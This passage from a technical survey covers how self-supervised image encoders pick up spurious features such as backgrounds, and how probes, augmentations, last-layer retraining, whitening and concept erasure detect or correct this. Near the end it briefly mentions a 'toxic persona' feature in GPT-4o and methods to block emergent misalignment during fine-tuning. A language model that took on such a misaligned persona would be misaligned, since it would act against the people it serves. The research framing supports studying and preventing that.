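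A linear probe can also miss a feature that the encoder represents in another form, as happened with disc colour in Othello. Kakati therefore repeated the measurements with two nonlinear probes, which found the same decline. This shows only that the factors became harder to read, since another probe might still recover them.

Even when a feature can be read from a model's representation, the model may not use it, as with the current intersection in the Manhattan models that failed after detours. To find out whether a model uses a feature, one has to change the feature, either inside the network or in the input, and see whether the output changes. Kauffmann and colleagues changed the input by adding a logo to photographs of trucks. The inductive bias probe tests whether a feature also guides the learning of new tasks.

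With labels for bird and background, a small set of probes for the bird type can separate the three faults. In the toy formula $h = b\,u + s\,v$, without noise and with $v$ longer than $u$, they would have these results:

| Fault | A separate probe for each background | One linear probe, equal groups | One linear probe, 95% on usual background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Chance | Chance | Fails on the rare groups |
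| Entangled | 100% | At most 75% | Fails on at least one rare group |
| Outweighed | 100% | 100% | Fails on the rare groups if the weight penalty is strong |

In the entangled case, a single threshold separates the bird types within one background, but no threshold classifies more than three of the four groups correctly. Real results are less clear-cut, because the bird and background directions can partly overlap and the probes can overfit.

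### Inspecting neighbours and groups

Anyone who can judge which images should be similar can check nearest neighbours without labels. This check also distinguishes the two encoders with equal spectra. In the original graph, measured along the bird and background directions, the squared distance from a waterbird on water is $4 \times 0.56 = 2.24$ to a landbird on water and $4 \times 0.76 = 3.04$ to a waterbird on land. The exchange swaps these two distances.

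A photograph of a gull in a forest is more informative than one of a gull at sea. The neighbours of a gull at sea will probably be other gulls at sea, whether the encoder matched the bird or the water. If few other photographs show gulls in forests, the neighbours of one that does can match only its bird or its background. If they are mostly sparrows in forests, the background dominates. BiLRP can then show which regions account for the similarity. It is not clear from the neighbours alone whether the bird type is missing from the representation or outweighed by the background, since the same sparrows would appear in both cases.

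Accuracy by group is the most direct measure of harm, but it requires labels for both the class and the suspected spurious feature. Low accuracy in a group shows that something is wrong but not what, and part of the problem may lie in the probe's training labels. The measure is also imprecise for small groups. If the classifier gets 60% of a group's 56 test photographs right, the margin of error is about 13 points in either direction.

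Often nobody knows which spurious feature to label. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look for the affected images with class labels alone. They average the vectors of each class and flag every image that is closer to another class's average than to its own. In their simplified model, a spurious feature has strength $B$ relative to the core feature and agrees with the class with probability $\rho$. The flagged images are exactly those that break the correlation if

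$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1$$

For the original four-group encoder, $B^2 = 0.76/0.56 \approx 1.36$. If 95% of birds are on their usual background, the left side is 1.22, so the method would flag the waterbirds on land and the landbirds on water. After the exchange, the left side is 0.66 and the method would flag nothing, which is correct in the sense that bird type is now the stronger feature.

With a weaker correlation, the method works only if the spurious feature is much stronger. At $\rho = 0.6$, $B^2$ has to exceed 5. In real data, the method may also flag mislabelled or unusual images, so someone has to look at the flagged images and work out what they have in common. Like the neighbours, the flagged images can indicate that the background dominates the bird type, but not whether the bird type is absent from the representation or present but outweighed by the background.

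### Splitting the vectors into candidate features

Sparse autoencoders, which revealed the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, can suggest features that nobody suspected. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, describe the standard version, which turns a vector $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$ and then reconstructs it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

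Training minimises $\lVert \hat x - x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the second term keeps most activations at zero. Training requires a large collection of vectors but no labels. People then look at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and try to name the feature.

The features an autoencoder finds aren't a definitive list of what the model represents. In Brzozowski and Chung's tests, about 20% of the features in standard autoencoders with about 4,000 features never became active, and earlier work found that retraining from a different random start can produce quite different features. The reconstruction error also gives little weight to directions with low variance. An autoencoder could therefore miss a low-variance feature, so failing to find a bird feature would not prove that the encoder lacks one.

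The benchmark SAEBench includes a test of whether an autoencoder's features are separate enough to remove a spurious correlation. As Brzozowski and Chung describe it, the test trains a classifier to predict one property, such as profession, from data in which it correlates with another, such as gender. It then zeroes the autoencoder features that encode gender and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. A high score means that one can remove the information about gender without losing much about profession.

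A high score is good evidence that the two properties are not entangled, but a low score is harder to interpret because the autoencoder may have mixed features that the model keeps separate. Brzozowski and Chung obtained different scores for the same language model by changing only how they trained the autoencoder. They tied the direction that detects a feature to the direction that reconstructs it. This raised the score for Pythia 160M at every level of sparsity, and for Gemma 2 2B except when very few features were active at once. Both are small language models, so the results don't show how well the test would work for an image encoder.

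### An order of tests for the bird encoder

The order below starts with the tests that require the least labelling:

1. Compute the effective rank and compare it with other runs of the same training method. A very low value is a reason to fix the training before doing anything else.
2. Look at the neighbours of a few dozen unusual photographs, such as gulls in forests and sparrows by the sea.
3. Label the birds and flag those that are closer to the average of the wrong class. If the flagged waterbirds are mostly on land, the background is the feature to investigate. If the photographs suggest no common feature, a sparse autoencoder can supply further candidates.
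4. Label the backgrounds too, and measure accuracy separately for the four groups, with enough test photographs in each.
5. If a rare group does badly, fit the separate and balanced probes, with an untrained encoder as the baseline, to find out whether the bird type is absent, entangled or outweighed.
6. Paste the same bird onto different backgrounds and check whether the classifier's answer changes.

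Inspecting the neighbours and flagged images can miss a weaker spurious feature, so it makes sense to measure group accuracy for any background likely to change in use, even if nothing looked suspicious in the earlier steps. For instance, if the classifier will run on photographs from a new nature reserve, the test set should include birds against that reserve's vegetation.

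## Corrections made during pretraining

When tests show that an encoder relies on the background, engineers can change how it trains. In the augmentation graph, a feature is strong if it is usually the same in both views of a photograph, so one option is to make the background differ between views more often. Engineers can also change the training photographs, the loss or the network. They can't tell from unlabelled photographs which feature is spurious, so most of these methods target whatever the encoder learns most easily, on the assumption that this is the spurious feature.

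### A network that hides shortcuts

Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, trained a second network, which they call a lens, to alter each image slightly so that the training task becomes harder. In one of their tasks, the encoder has to predict whether an image is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This should require knowing what objects look like, but the lettering in a watermark also gives the answer. If $f$ is the encoder and $g$ the lens, the lens minimises

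$$-\mathcal{L}(f(g(x)),\, y) + \lambda \lVert x - g(x)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the encoder's loss and $y$ the correct answer for image $x$. The first term favours changes that make the encoder fail, and the second limits how much the pixels can change. Both networks train at the same time, so the encoder has to find other ways to solve the task as the lens removes the easy ones.

As a test, Minderer and colleagues added a small arrow to every CIFAR-10 image to show which way was up. A probe on the resulting encoder classified 17.8% of the objects correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. With the lens, accuracy was 76.8%, close to the 81.8% for images without arrows.

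On ImageNet, the lens raised probe accuracy by 1.8 to 3.7 points for four training tasks that contrastive methods have since largely replaced. With SimCLR, ImageNet accuracy fell below the usual 68.9% at every setting of $\lambda$, probably because SimCLR's augmentations already blur and recolour images much as the lens does. But SimCLR's average score after fine-tuning on a benchmark of 19 varied tasks rose from 48.8 to 51.5.

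The lens needs no labels during pretraining, although Minderer and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on labelled images. The penalty on pixel changes encourages the lens to hide small features, such as text and colour fringes. The lens is poorly suited to Waterbirds because replacing a whole forest background would incur a very large penalty.

### Hiding a feature only some of the time

A viewmaker is a similar network that also receives random numbers, so it can hide a feature in one view of a photograph and leave it visible in another. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) argue in *Feature Dropout* that good augmentations in general work this way, preventing the model from solving the task with an easy feature every time without removing that feature from the representation.

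In the four-group graph, hiding a feature occasionally can be enough to change which feature a small encoder keeps. If each view independently shows the wrong value of a feature with probability $q$, the feature's eigenvalue is $(1-2q)^2$. Raising this probability from 6.4% to 15% for the background lowers the background's eigenvalue from 0.76 to 0.49, below the bird type's 0.56. An encoder with room for only one of these features then keeps the bird type, and a larger encoder keeps both. At 50%, the background's eigenvalue is zero and every encoder loses the background.

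Tamkin and colleagues added shapes, digits or letters to CIFAR-10 photographs and trained SimCLR encoders with either its standard augmentations or a viewmaker. They then fitted one probe for the object in the photograph and another for the added feature:

| Added feature | Object, standard views | Object, viewmaker | Added feature, standard views | Added feature, viewmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
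| Shape | 76.0% | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Digit | 58.8% | 69.3% | 86.7% | 94.3% |
| Letter | 74.8% | 71.9% | 94.1% | 96.9% |

The viewmaker often drew over the digits and letters until they were illegible, yet the encoder represented them better than it did with the standard augmentations. On photographs with nothing added, the standard augmentations gave slightly higher accuracy (86.2% against 84.5%). The viewmaker also didn't eliminate feature suppression, since adding digits still lowered the encoder's accuracy on the objects by about 15 points.

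The results were similar for recordings of spoken digits over background noise. With the viewmaker, probes identified 60.8% of the digits and 97.0% of the noises. The best results with two sets of standard audio augmentations were 53.6% for digits and 47.2% for noises.

Tamkin and colleagues also prove a version of the effect for a linear encoder. If the encoder has partly learned one feature, adding noise to that feature makes the next small step of gradient descent improve the features the encoder has not yet learned well. Without the noise, the encoder can already identify most matching views from the feature it has partly learned, so little error remains to drive further learning. The proof requires small weights and covers a single step, though simulations of longer training agreed with it.

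### Generated backgrounds

If engineers already know that the background is spurious, they can replace it. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, did this in four steps:

1. An object detector finds the bird from its class name, and a segmentation model outlines it.
2. An image generator fills in the rest of the picture four times, following written descriptions of an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest.
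3. The encoder trains with a contrastive loss in which two of these pictures form a positive pair.
4. Fine-tuning on the labels gives extra weight to the group with the highest loss, as in Sagawa and colleagues' method.

Two of the four pictures show water and two show land, so a random pair has the same kind of background only a third of the time. An encoder therefore gains nothing by matching backgrounds. But both pictures in a pair contain the same cut-out bird in the same pose, so the encoder could learn to match the bird's outline instead of the features that identify the species.

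Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, and it fell to 89.6% without the contrastive step, which suggests that the step helps. But the gain over simpler methods is small and within the margin of error. Yadav and colleagues list 91.6% for Sagawa and colleagues' method without generated pictures, and 92.3% for a method that only refits the classifier on balanced data. The improvement was clearer on a version of MetaShift that tests models on pictures of cats and dogs on shelves, a setting absent from training. Accuracy there was 81.7%, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative.

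The method requires much more prior knowledge than a lens or a viewmaker. It uses class names to find the objects, group labels for fine-tuning, and descriptions written by someone who knows which feature to vary. The encoder started from ImageNet weights, so the results don't show how the method would perform if the encoder were pretrained from scratch.

### Sampling slowly learned examples more often

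Changing how often each photograph appears in training can weaken the correlation between bird and background. Hamidieh and colleagues tried resampling by known groups, but it did not help consistently. Zhu and colleagues instead use how quickly the model learns each image to estimate which images break a correlation, because the representations of the two views of such an image become similar later in training.

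For each image, their method keeps a running average $s$ of the similarity between its two views. It then sets the image's sampling weight to

$$h(s) = \max\left(0,\; s^* - \gamma\,(s - s^*)\right)$$

where $s^*$ is a low percentile of all the averages and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the method favours slow images. With $s^* = 0.60$ and $\gamma = 10$, an image at 0.55 has a weight of 1.1 and an image at 0.64 has a weight of 0.2. Images above 0.66 drop out until the next update of the weights.

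On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this sampling method raised SimCLR's accuracy from 44.1% to 48.0% when 95% of the images followed the correlation, but only from 23.0% to 24.2% at 99.5%. At 99.5%, 228 of about 45,000 images had a randomly chosen corruption, so the sampler had few exceptions to sample. DINO, Barlow Twins and SimSiam also improved at every level. On CelebA, recall for blond men rose only from 37.2% to 38.9%. Zhu and colleagues left out Waterbirds because it is too small.

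Pretraining requires no labels, but an image that the model learns slowly does not always break a correlation. Cluttered photographs, or ones where cropping often misses the bird, may also have dissimilar views, and the method will then sample them more often too.

Even perfect sampling has a limit, since the background was the stronger feature in the four-group graph with equal groups.

### Changing the loss

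Robinson and colleagues' implicit feature modification makes the comparison harder by shifting the embeddings instead of the pixels. Let $v$ be the embedding of a view, scaled to length 1, $v^+$ that of its partner and $v_i^-$ those of other images. The shift of length $\varepsilon$ that raises the contrastive loss most moves $v^+$ to $v^+ - \varepsilon v$ and each $v_i^-$ to $v_i^- + \varepsilon v$. Because $v$ has length 1, each similarity changes by exactly $\varepsilon$, and the loss becomes

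$$-\log \frac{e^{(v\cdot v^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(v\cdot v^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(v\cdot v_i^- + \varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one, which adds almost no computation. Suppose the partner's similarity is 0.9, the only negative's is 0.2, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The ordinary loss is 0.22 and the modified loss is 0.31, so an encoder that already separates the two images can reduce the loss by more if it finds further differences between them.

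On images with known colours, shapes and textures, the method improved probe accuracy for all three features at every temperature tested, whereas changing the temperature alone had improved some at the expense of others. Gains on ordinary images were smaller. Robinson and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On medical images from a study of chronic lung disease, the $R^2$ for predicting a measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615, while results for several graded outcomes hardly changed.

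The method needs no labels or knowledge of the spurious feature, but it doesn't target that feature. It shifts embeddings along $v$, which combines everything the encoder extracts from the image, including the bird if the encoder represents it. This may be why it did less well against a planted correlation. When Zhu and colleagues tried it on corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 44.1% to at most 45.4%, compared with 48.0% for their own method.

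### Pruning the late layers

Hamidieh and colleagues' LateTVG creates a harder positive pair by changing the network. One view of a photograph goes through the normal encoder, and the other goes through a copy in which the smallest weights in the last few layers are set to zero. Training makes the two outputs similar. After each epoch, the method makes a new pruned copy from the updated encoder.

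Hamidieh and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to help. They believe late layers contain both the core and the spurious features, so an encoder that must tolerate changes there may learn more difficult features. Pruning also tends to hurt a network's performance most on rare examples, which would raise their loss and give them more influence on training. Pretraining needs no labels, but using worst-group accuracy to choose which layers to prune, and by how much, does.

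The table shows worst-group accuracy for SimSiam, for LateTVG with its best setting, and averaged over its five best settings:

| Dataset | SimSiam | LateTVG, best setting | LateTVG, five best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 83.1% | 81.8% |
| Coloured MNIST | 80.7% | 83.1% | 77.2% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 79.6% | 60.3% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 61.4% | 54.6% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

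The 79.6% worst-group accuracy for MetaShift is doubtful, because Hamidieh and colleagues list an average accuracy of 70.1% beside it, and a model's average can't be lower than its worst-group accuracy. The 60.3% is a safer estimate and still a large improvement. On Waterbirds, the gain over the five best settings is only 3.6 points.

Unexpectedly, spurious connectivity in the Waterbirds representations barely fell, from 44.9% to 44.6%, while invariant connectivity rose from 9.4% to 13.5%. LateTVG therefore made the background harder to read from them without making the bird type much easier. Pretraining SimSiam on ImageNet, with no correction, had raised worst-group accuracy far more.

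The test on Hard ImageNet also suggests that pruning can remove useful information. With the strongest pruning, accuracy on images with the object covered fell from 53.5% to 42.4%, but accuracy on the original images fell by the same 11.1 points. Milder pruning had a slightly better balance, with losses of 2.4 points on the covered images and 1.5 points on the originals.

### When the easy feature is the one a task needs

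A later task may require an easy feature. When Minderer and colleagues trained a lens for the rotation task, its smallest changes hid the eyes and noses of dogs. Eyes and noses make it easy to tell which way up a dog is, but they are also useful for recognising dogs. Tamkin and colleagues give colour as another example, because many bird species are hard to identify without it.

Exchanging the bird and the background in the graph gives the bird type an eigenvalue of 0.76 and the background 0.56. If a viewmaker targets the easier feature, which is now the bird type, and lowers its eigenvalue to 0.49, an encoder with one spare direction drops the bird. In the original graph, the encoder kept the bird after the same intervention.

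Minderer and colleagues therefore give the probe two vectors for each image, one with the lens and one without. For the rotation task, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 46.9% to 48.6%, although part of the gain came from the longer vector. Accuracy at recognising scenes, however, fell from 41.8% to 40.6%. With SimCLR, they fine-tuned the encoder instead, and the average score on natural photographs fell from 51.1 to 50.0, although the overall average rose.

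Learning-speed sampling depends less on which feature is easier to learn. A photograph of a gull in a forest breaks the correlation between bird and habitat, so showing it more often can help whether the later task is to name the bird or the habitat. Yadav and colleagues' method avoids assuming which feature is easier because a person chooses what to vary, but its encoder would poorly suit a park service that wants to sort photographs by habitat.

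### Data selection for large encoders

Researchers have not shown that any of these methods works at the scale of current foundation models. In the largest trial, Minderer and colleagues trained a network with about 24 million parameters on 1.3 million ImageNet images, while the largest DINOv3 encoder has 7 billion parameters. Hamidieh and colleagues say they couldn't evaluate LateTVG on large datasets because these have no labels for spurious features. LeJEPA and Gram anchoring have worked in encoders with more than a billion parameters, but neither is designed to remove a spurious feature.

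Meta's DINO encoders rely on data selection as well as augmentation. For DINOv2, Meta removed near-duplicates from a large pool of web images and selected those that resembled images in established datasets. For DINOv3, it also grouped the pool into clusters and sampled from them more evenly. These steps reduce repetition and make rare subjects more common in the training data, which may weaken some correlations.

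The choice of data matters even for a small encoder. When Minderer and colleagues trained one on a million YouTube frames instead of ImageNet, accuracy fell, partly because the frames contain more logos, credits and black bars. Adding the lens recovered about half of the lost accuracy on ImageNet classification, so changing the views can partly compensate for less carefully selected data.

Selecting data in this way depends on an existing encoder to measure how similar images are. If that encoder groups photographs of gulls in forests with photographs of sparrows in forests, sampling evenly from the clusters won't make gulls any more common among the forest photographs.

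## Corrections made after pretraining

Most people who use a pretrained encoder can't repeat its pretraining. They can still refit the classifier that reads its vectors, edit the vectors, or train the network further. Refitting the classifier takes the least computation, and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that it is often enough. Their method works as follows:

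1. Train the whole network on the labels as usual, ignoring the groups.
2. Discard the last layer, and collect held-out examples with equal numbers from each group.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the vectors of these examples, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Repeat this with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

They tested it on two image datasets and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences are related, and negation words misleadingly suggest a contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the misleading cue is the mention of groups such as Muslims or women. The table compares the original last layer with the new one:

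| Dataset | Worst group, original | Worst group, retrained | Average, original | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Sagawa and colleagues' method, which needs group labels for the whole training set, did slightly worse on Waterbirds and CivilComments and slightly better on the other two. Since the encoder stayed fixed, its vectors must already have contained the information behind these gains. In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird type. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds even though the background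 alone was enough to predict every training label.

Retraining only the last layer can't correct every error learned in pretraining. When an image's shape and texture suggested different classes, a network trained on ImageNet classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images without their natural textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Retraining the last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

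### Why balanced probes failed on small encoders

Hamidieh and colleagues also fitted their probes to balanced groups, yet found large gaps on several datasets. The two results are compatible because the encoders differed. Kirichenko and colleagues' image networks started from ImageNet weights and were then trained on the task's labels, while Hamidieh and colleagues trained small encoders from scratch without labels. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) says the main premise of last-layer retraining is that ordinary training learns features well and independently. The method therefore requires the encoder to represent the core feature and keep it separate from other features.

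A comparison of penalties by Hamidieh and colleagues helps to tell which fault their encoders had. They fitted three versions of the balanced probe to each SimSiam encoder, one without a penalty, one with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights (L1) and one with a penalty on their squares (L2). These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 66.1% | 77.5% | 76.7% |
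| Coloured MNIST | 76.3% | 78.9% | 81.3% |
| MetaShift | 41.8% | 48.1% | 45.6% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 41.1% | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| Waterbirds | 47.4% | 47.5% | 47.2% |

On CelebA, a better readout of the same vectors gained 11 points, so the encoder had represented hair colour. On Waterbirds, no penalty helped, which fits the earlier signs that the vectors didn't encode bird type. Retraining the last layer can therefore help when the encoder represents a feature but the classifier gives other features more weight. If the encoder doesn't represent the feature, a different encoder is needed, such as one pretrained on ImageNet.

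### Whitening the vectors first

Whitening transforms the representation so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This removes the advantage that a penalised probe gives to high-variance directions. Unlike last-layer retraining, whitening does not require anyone to know the spurious feature and label it.

In the four-group graph, a probe trained only on waterbirds on water and landbirds on land gave a waterbird on land a score of −0.20. If we whiten the vectors using unlabelled photographs in which all four groups are equally common, the vector becomes $(s, b)$, the probe gives both numbers equal weight, and the waterbird on land scores $1 - 1 = 0$. The background no longer outweighs the bird, but some labelled birds on unusual backgrounds are still needed for the probe to give the bird more weight.

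Whitening can work even when only a few labelled birds are off their usual background. With 95% of them on their usual background and a very heavy penalty, the unwhitened score was −0.12. Whitening estimated from these labelled photographs also removes the correlation of 0.9 between bird and background, and the probe's score then depends on $b$ alone. Standardisation equalises the variance of each coordinate but leaves correlations in place, so it gives a score of only $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$.

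This works so well because the example has no noise. Holstege and colleagues prove what happens when the core and spurious features both have noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and the vectors have more noise coordinates than there are training examples. Their formulas imply that after whitening, the ratio of the spurious feature's influence to the core feature's is

$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1 + \sigma^2 - \rho^2}$$

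where $\rho$ is the correlation between the label and the spurious feature. The spurious feature's scale has dropped out. If it agrees with the label 90% of the time, $\rho$ is 0.8, and the ratio is about 2% for $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ but 59% for $\sigma^2 = 1$. Whitening stops the probe from preferring a feature for its size, but a noisy core feature still leaves it with a good reason to use the background as well.

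In Holstege and colleagues' experiments, whitening beat standardisation by 23.6 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Standardisation did worse there than leaving the vectors unchanged, perhaps because the coordinates of a real encoder don't correspond to single features. On MultiNLI, whitening made no significant difference to an ordinary probe. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature, and that the task may sometimes need them. Adding whitening to last-layer retraining further improved results on Waterbirds but had no significant effect on the other two datasets.

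Whitening can also do damage. When the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples, it greatly magnifies directions that contain only noise, so Holstege and colleagues use a more cautious estimate of the variances. Whitening also relies on the strong feature being the spurious one. When bird and background are exchanged in the four-group graph, the ordinary probe gives a waterbird on land the correct score of $+0.20$, and whitening lowers it to 0.

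### Using the model's own errors

Group labels are often incomplete. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that protecting only the known groups gives no guarantee for the others and can make a classifier worse on a group missing from the list. Their method, MARLA, uses the model's errors instead. It gives each held-out example $i$ a weight proportional to

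$$\exp\left(\gamma\,(1 - p_i)\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to the right class. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with a probability of 0.2 gets about 16 times the weight of one with 0.9. MARLA then finds the few directions along which the weighted examples vary most, and learns a correction to the classifier's scores that can use only those directions.

The probe trained on the two majority groups misclassifies landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. If nearly all the weight falls on these birds, the weighted data lie along one direction, from the landbirds on water to the waterbirds on land. Adding a bird's position along this direction to its score raises the score of a waterbird on land from −0.20 to 0.95 and lowers the score of a waterbird on water from 1.32 to 1.15, so both birds are classified correctly.

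When no group labels were used for training or tuning, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. It improved on ordinary training by 6.1 points on one set of hospital records and 0.9 on another. The correction is a linear function of the same vectors, so it can't restore a feature they lack. It also requires some of the rare examples to be in the held-out set. Mislabelled or blurred images can cause errors too, and the chosen directions may then be unrelated to any spurious feature.

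Li and colleagues use the images that their detection method flags to correct the representation. Within each class, they average the flagged images and the rest separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages. If 95% of waterbirds are on water, the ordinary class average is shifted strongly towards water, but the midpoint is not. They then learn a rescaling of each coordinate to bring every image closer to its class's midpoint, and refit the classifier. Across their benchmarks, this raised worst-group accuracy by an average of about 20 points over ordinary training. Because each coordinate is rescaled separately, the method can't cleanly remove a background spread over the same coordinates as the bird. Like the detection method, it needs a strong spurious feature.

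### Erasing a concept from the vectors

If someone has labelled the backgrounds, they can try to remove that information before fitting any classifier. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) give an exact method for this in *LEACE*. For a binary concept, it replaces each vector $h$ with

$$r(h) = h - c\;\frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \bar h)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average vector, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the vectors and $c$ the covariance between the vectors and the concept's label. Afterwards, both values of the concept have the same average vector. No linear classifier can then predict the concept better than a constant guess on the data used to fit the formula. Of all linear edits with this property, LEACE changes the vectors least in terms of average squared distance.

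In the toy formula $h = b\,u + s\,v$ with four equal groups, erasing the background leaves exactly the bird term $b\,u$, even if the directions $u$ and $v$ partly overlap. Deleting everything along $v$ is worse because it also removes the part of $u$ that lies in that direction. If $u$ and $v$ are parallel, however, erasing the background gives zero for every photograph, so the information about the bird is lost too.

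Correlation causes a less obvious loss. If both bird types are equally common but 95% of the birds are on their usual background, the erased vector is

$$r(h) = (b - 0.9\,s)\,u$$

A waterbird on water now has the vector $0.1\,u$ and a waterbird on land has $1.9\,u$. A threshold at zero still separates the bird types, but birds on their usual background have lost nine tenths of their signal, so a little noise would be enough to push them across the threshold. This happens because most of what predicts the background also predicts the bird. Balancing the groups before computing the covariances avoids the loss. The same problem might help explain why ComBat often lowered accuracy on pathology slides when hospital and diagnosis were correlated.

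The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In this example, a nonlinear classifier can recover the background perfectly, because $0.1\,u$ always means water and $1.9\,u$ always means land. The background can influence the answers again if the classifier is a neural network or if further training changes the encoder.

### Removing features that a person recognises

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for reducing a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature without labels for that feature. SHIFT uses a sparse autoencoder to find the internal features that most affect the classifier's answers. A person inspects the text that activates each feature and sets to zero the features they judge irrelevant to the task. In the main example, a classifier predicts people's professions from biographies, and the person removes features that respond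 to gender. Kauffmann and colleagues similarly removed text-sensitive feature maps from CLIP.

SHIFT has no guarantee like LEACE's. The edit sets certain activations to zero, but information about gender may remain in features that the person overlooked or in the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If one feature responds to both nurses and women, the person has to choose between keeping the shortcut and losing some evidence about the profession. Brzozowski and Chung use a benchmark adapted from SHIFT to measure how well features separate such attributes. The spurious attribute is specified in advance, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a person would have recognised it.

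### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Fine-tuning can restore a feature that the encoder dropped, but it can also damage features that were already good. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analyse this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. In a network with a linear encoder $B$ and a last layer $w$, one training example $x$ changes the encoder in proportion to

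$$-(\text{error})\; w\,x^\top$$

The change affects other inputs only to the extent that they overlap with $x$. Unfamiliar inputs keep their old features, while the last layer adapts to the new features of the training inputs.

Suppose one gull photograph is in the training set and another, of an unfamiliar kind, doesn't overlap with it in this sense. The encoder initially gives both a feature value of 1, and the right score for both is 1, so a last layer with a weight of 1 would score both correctly. If the weight instead starts at 0 and both layers learn at the same small rate, then by the time the training photograph gets the right score, its feature value has grown to 1.27 and the weight has reached only 0.79. The unfamiliar photograph still has a feature value of 1, so its score is 0.79.

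The remedy is to fit a linear probe first and use it as the last layer when fine-tuning begins. In the example, the weight then starts at 1, so the error is zero and the encoder doesn't change. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found in experiments that ordinary fine-tuning tended to do better than a probe alone on familiar kinds of images and worse on unfamiliar ones. Fitting the probe first and then fine-tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both, on average.

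Starting fine-tuning from a trained probe protects whatever the probe has learned, including its mistakes. A probe trained only on images of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land classifies all its training examples correctly, so fine-tuning on the same images does little to reduce the model's reliance on the background. A probe trained on balanced groups is a better starting point, although fine-tuning on correlated data afterwards can bring that reliance back.

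### Blocking a shortcut during fine-tuning

In a language model, the unwanted feature may be a persona, as in emergent misalignment. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) use concept ablation fine-tuning to try to prevent the model from learning to rely on such a feature. They use principal components or a sparse autoencoder to identify directions in the model's internal vectors that correspond to the feature. They then remove these directions from the vectors during fine-tuning, so training can't lower the loss by using them.

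Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that this also blocks legitimate uses of the concept, and that it requires someone to identify the concept first. Their alternative, GRASP, looks for the spurious direction in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. They use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and adds a small, simple correction $\Delta W$ to many of the weight matrices:

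1. Fine-tune the model as usual.
2. For each correction $\Delta W$, find the pair of directions $p$ and $q$ for which it has the strongest effect. When a layer's input lies along $q$, the correction shifts its output along $p$.
3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the start, subtracting from every gradient $g$ its component along that pair, $(p^\top g\,q)\,p\,q^\top$.

The second run can't strengthen this connection, but any use that the original model made of it remains.

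The method depends on the strongest change being the spurious one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that it will be, under three assumptions. The spurious feature must push the weights in the same direction in every training example. The task must instead be varied, with its average push spread about equally over $r$ different directions. Finally, the spurious push must be much larger than the task's average push, and much larger than the random variation that is left after averaging over all the examples. If $p_S$ and $q_S$ are the true spurious directions, then

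$$|p \cdot p_S|\;|q \cdot q_S| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2\lVert\mu\rVert}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r}} - O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

where $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is the size of the task's average push, $\bar\alpha$ the average size of the spurious one, $\tau$ the amount of random variation between examples and $N$ the number of examples. Ignoring the last term, if the task's push is a fifth as large as the spurious one and spread over 16 directions, the left side is at least 0.9. If the task's push is twice as large as the spurious one, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

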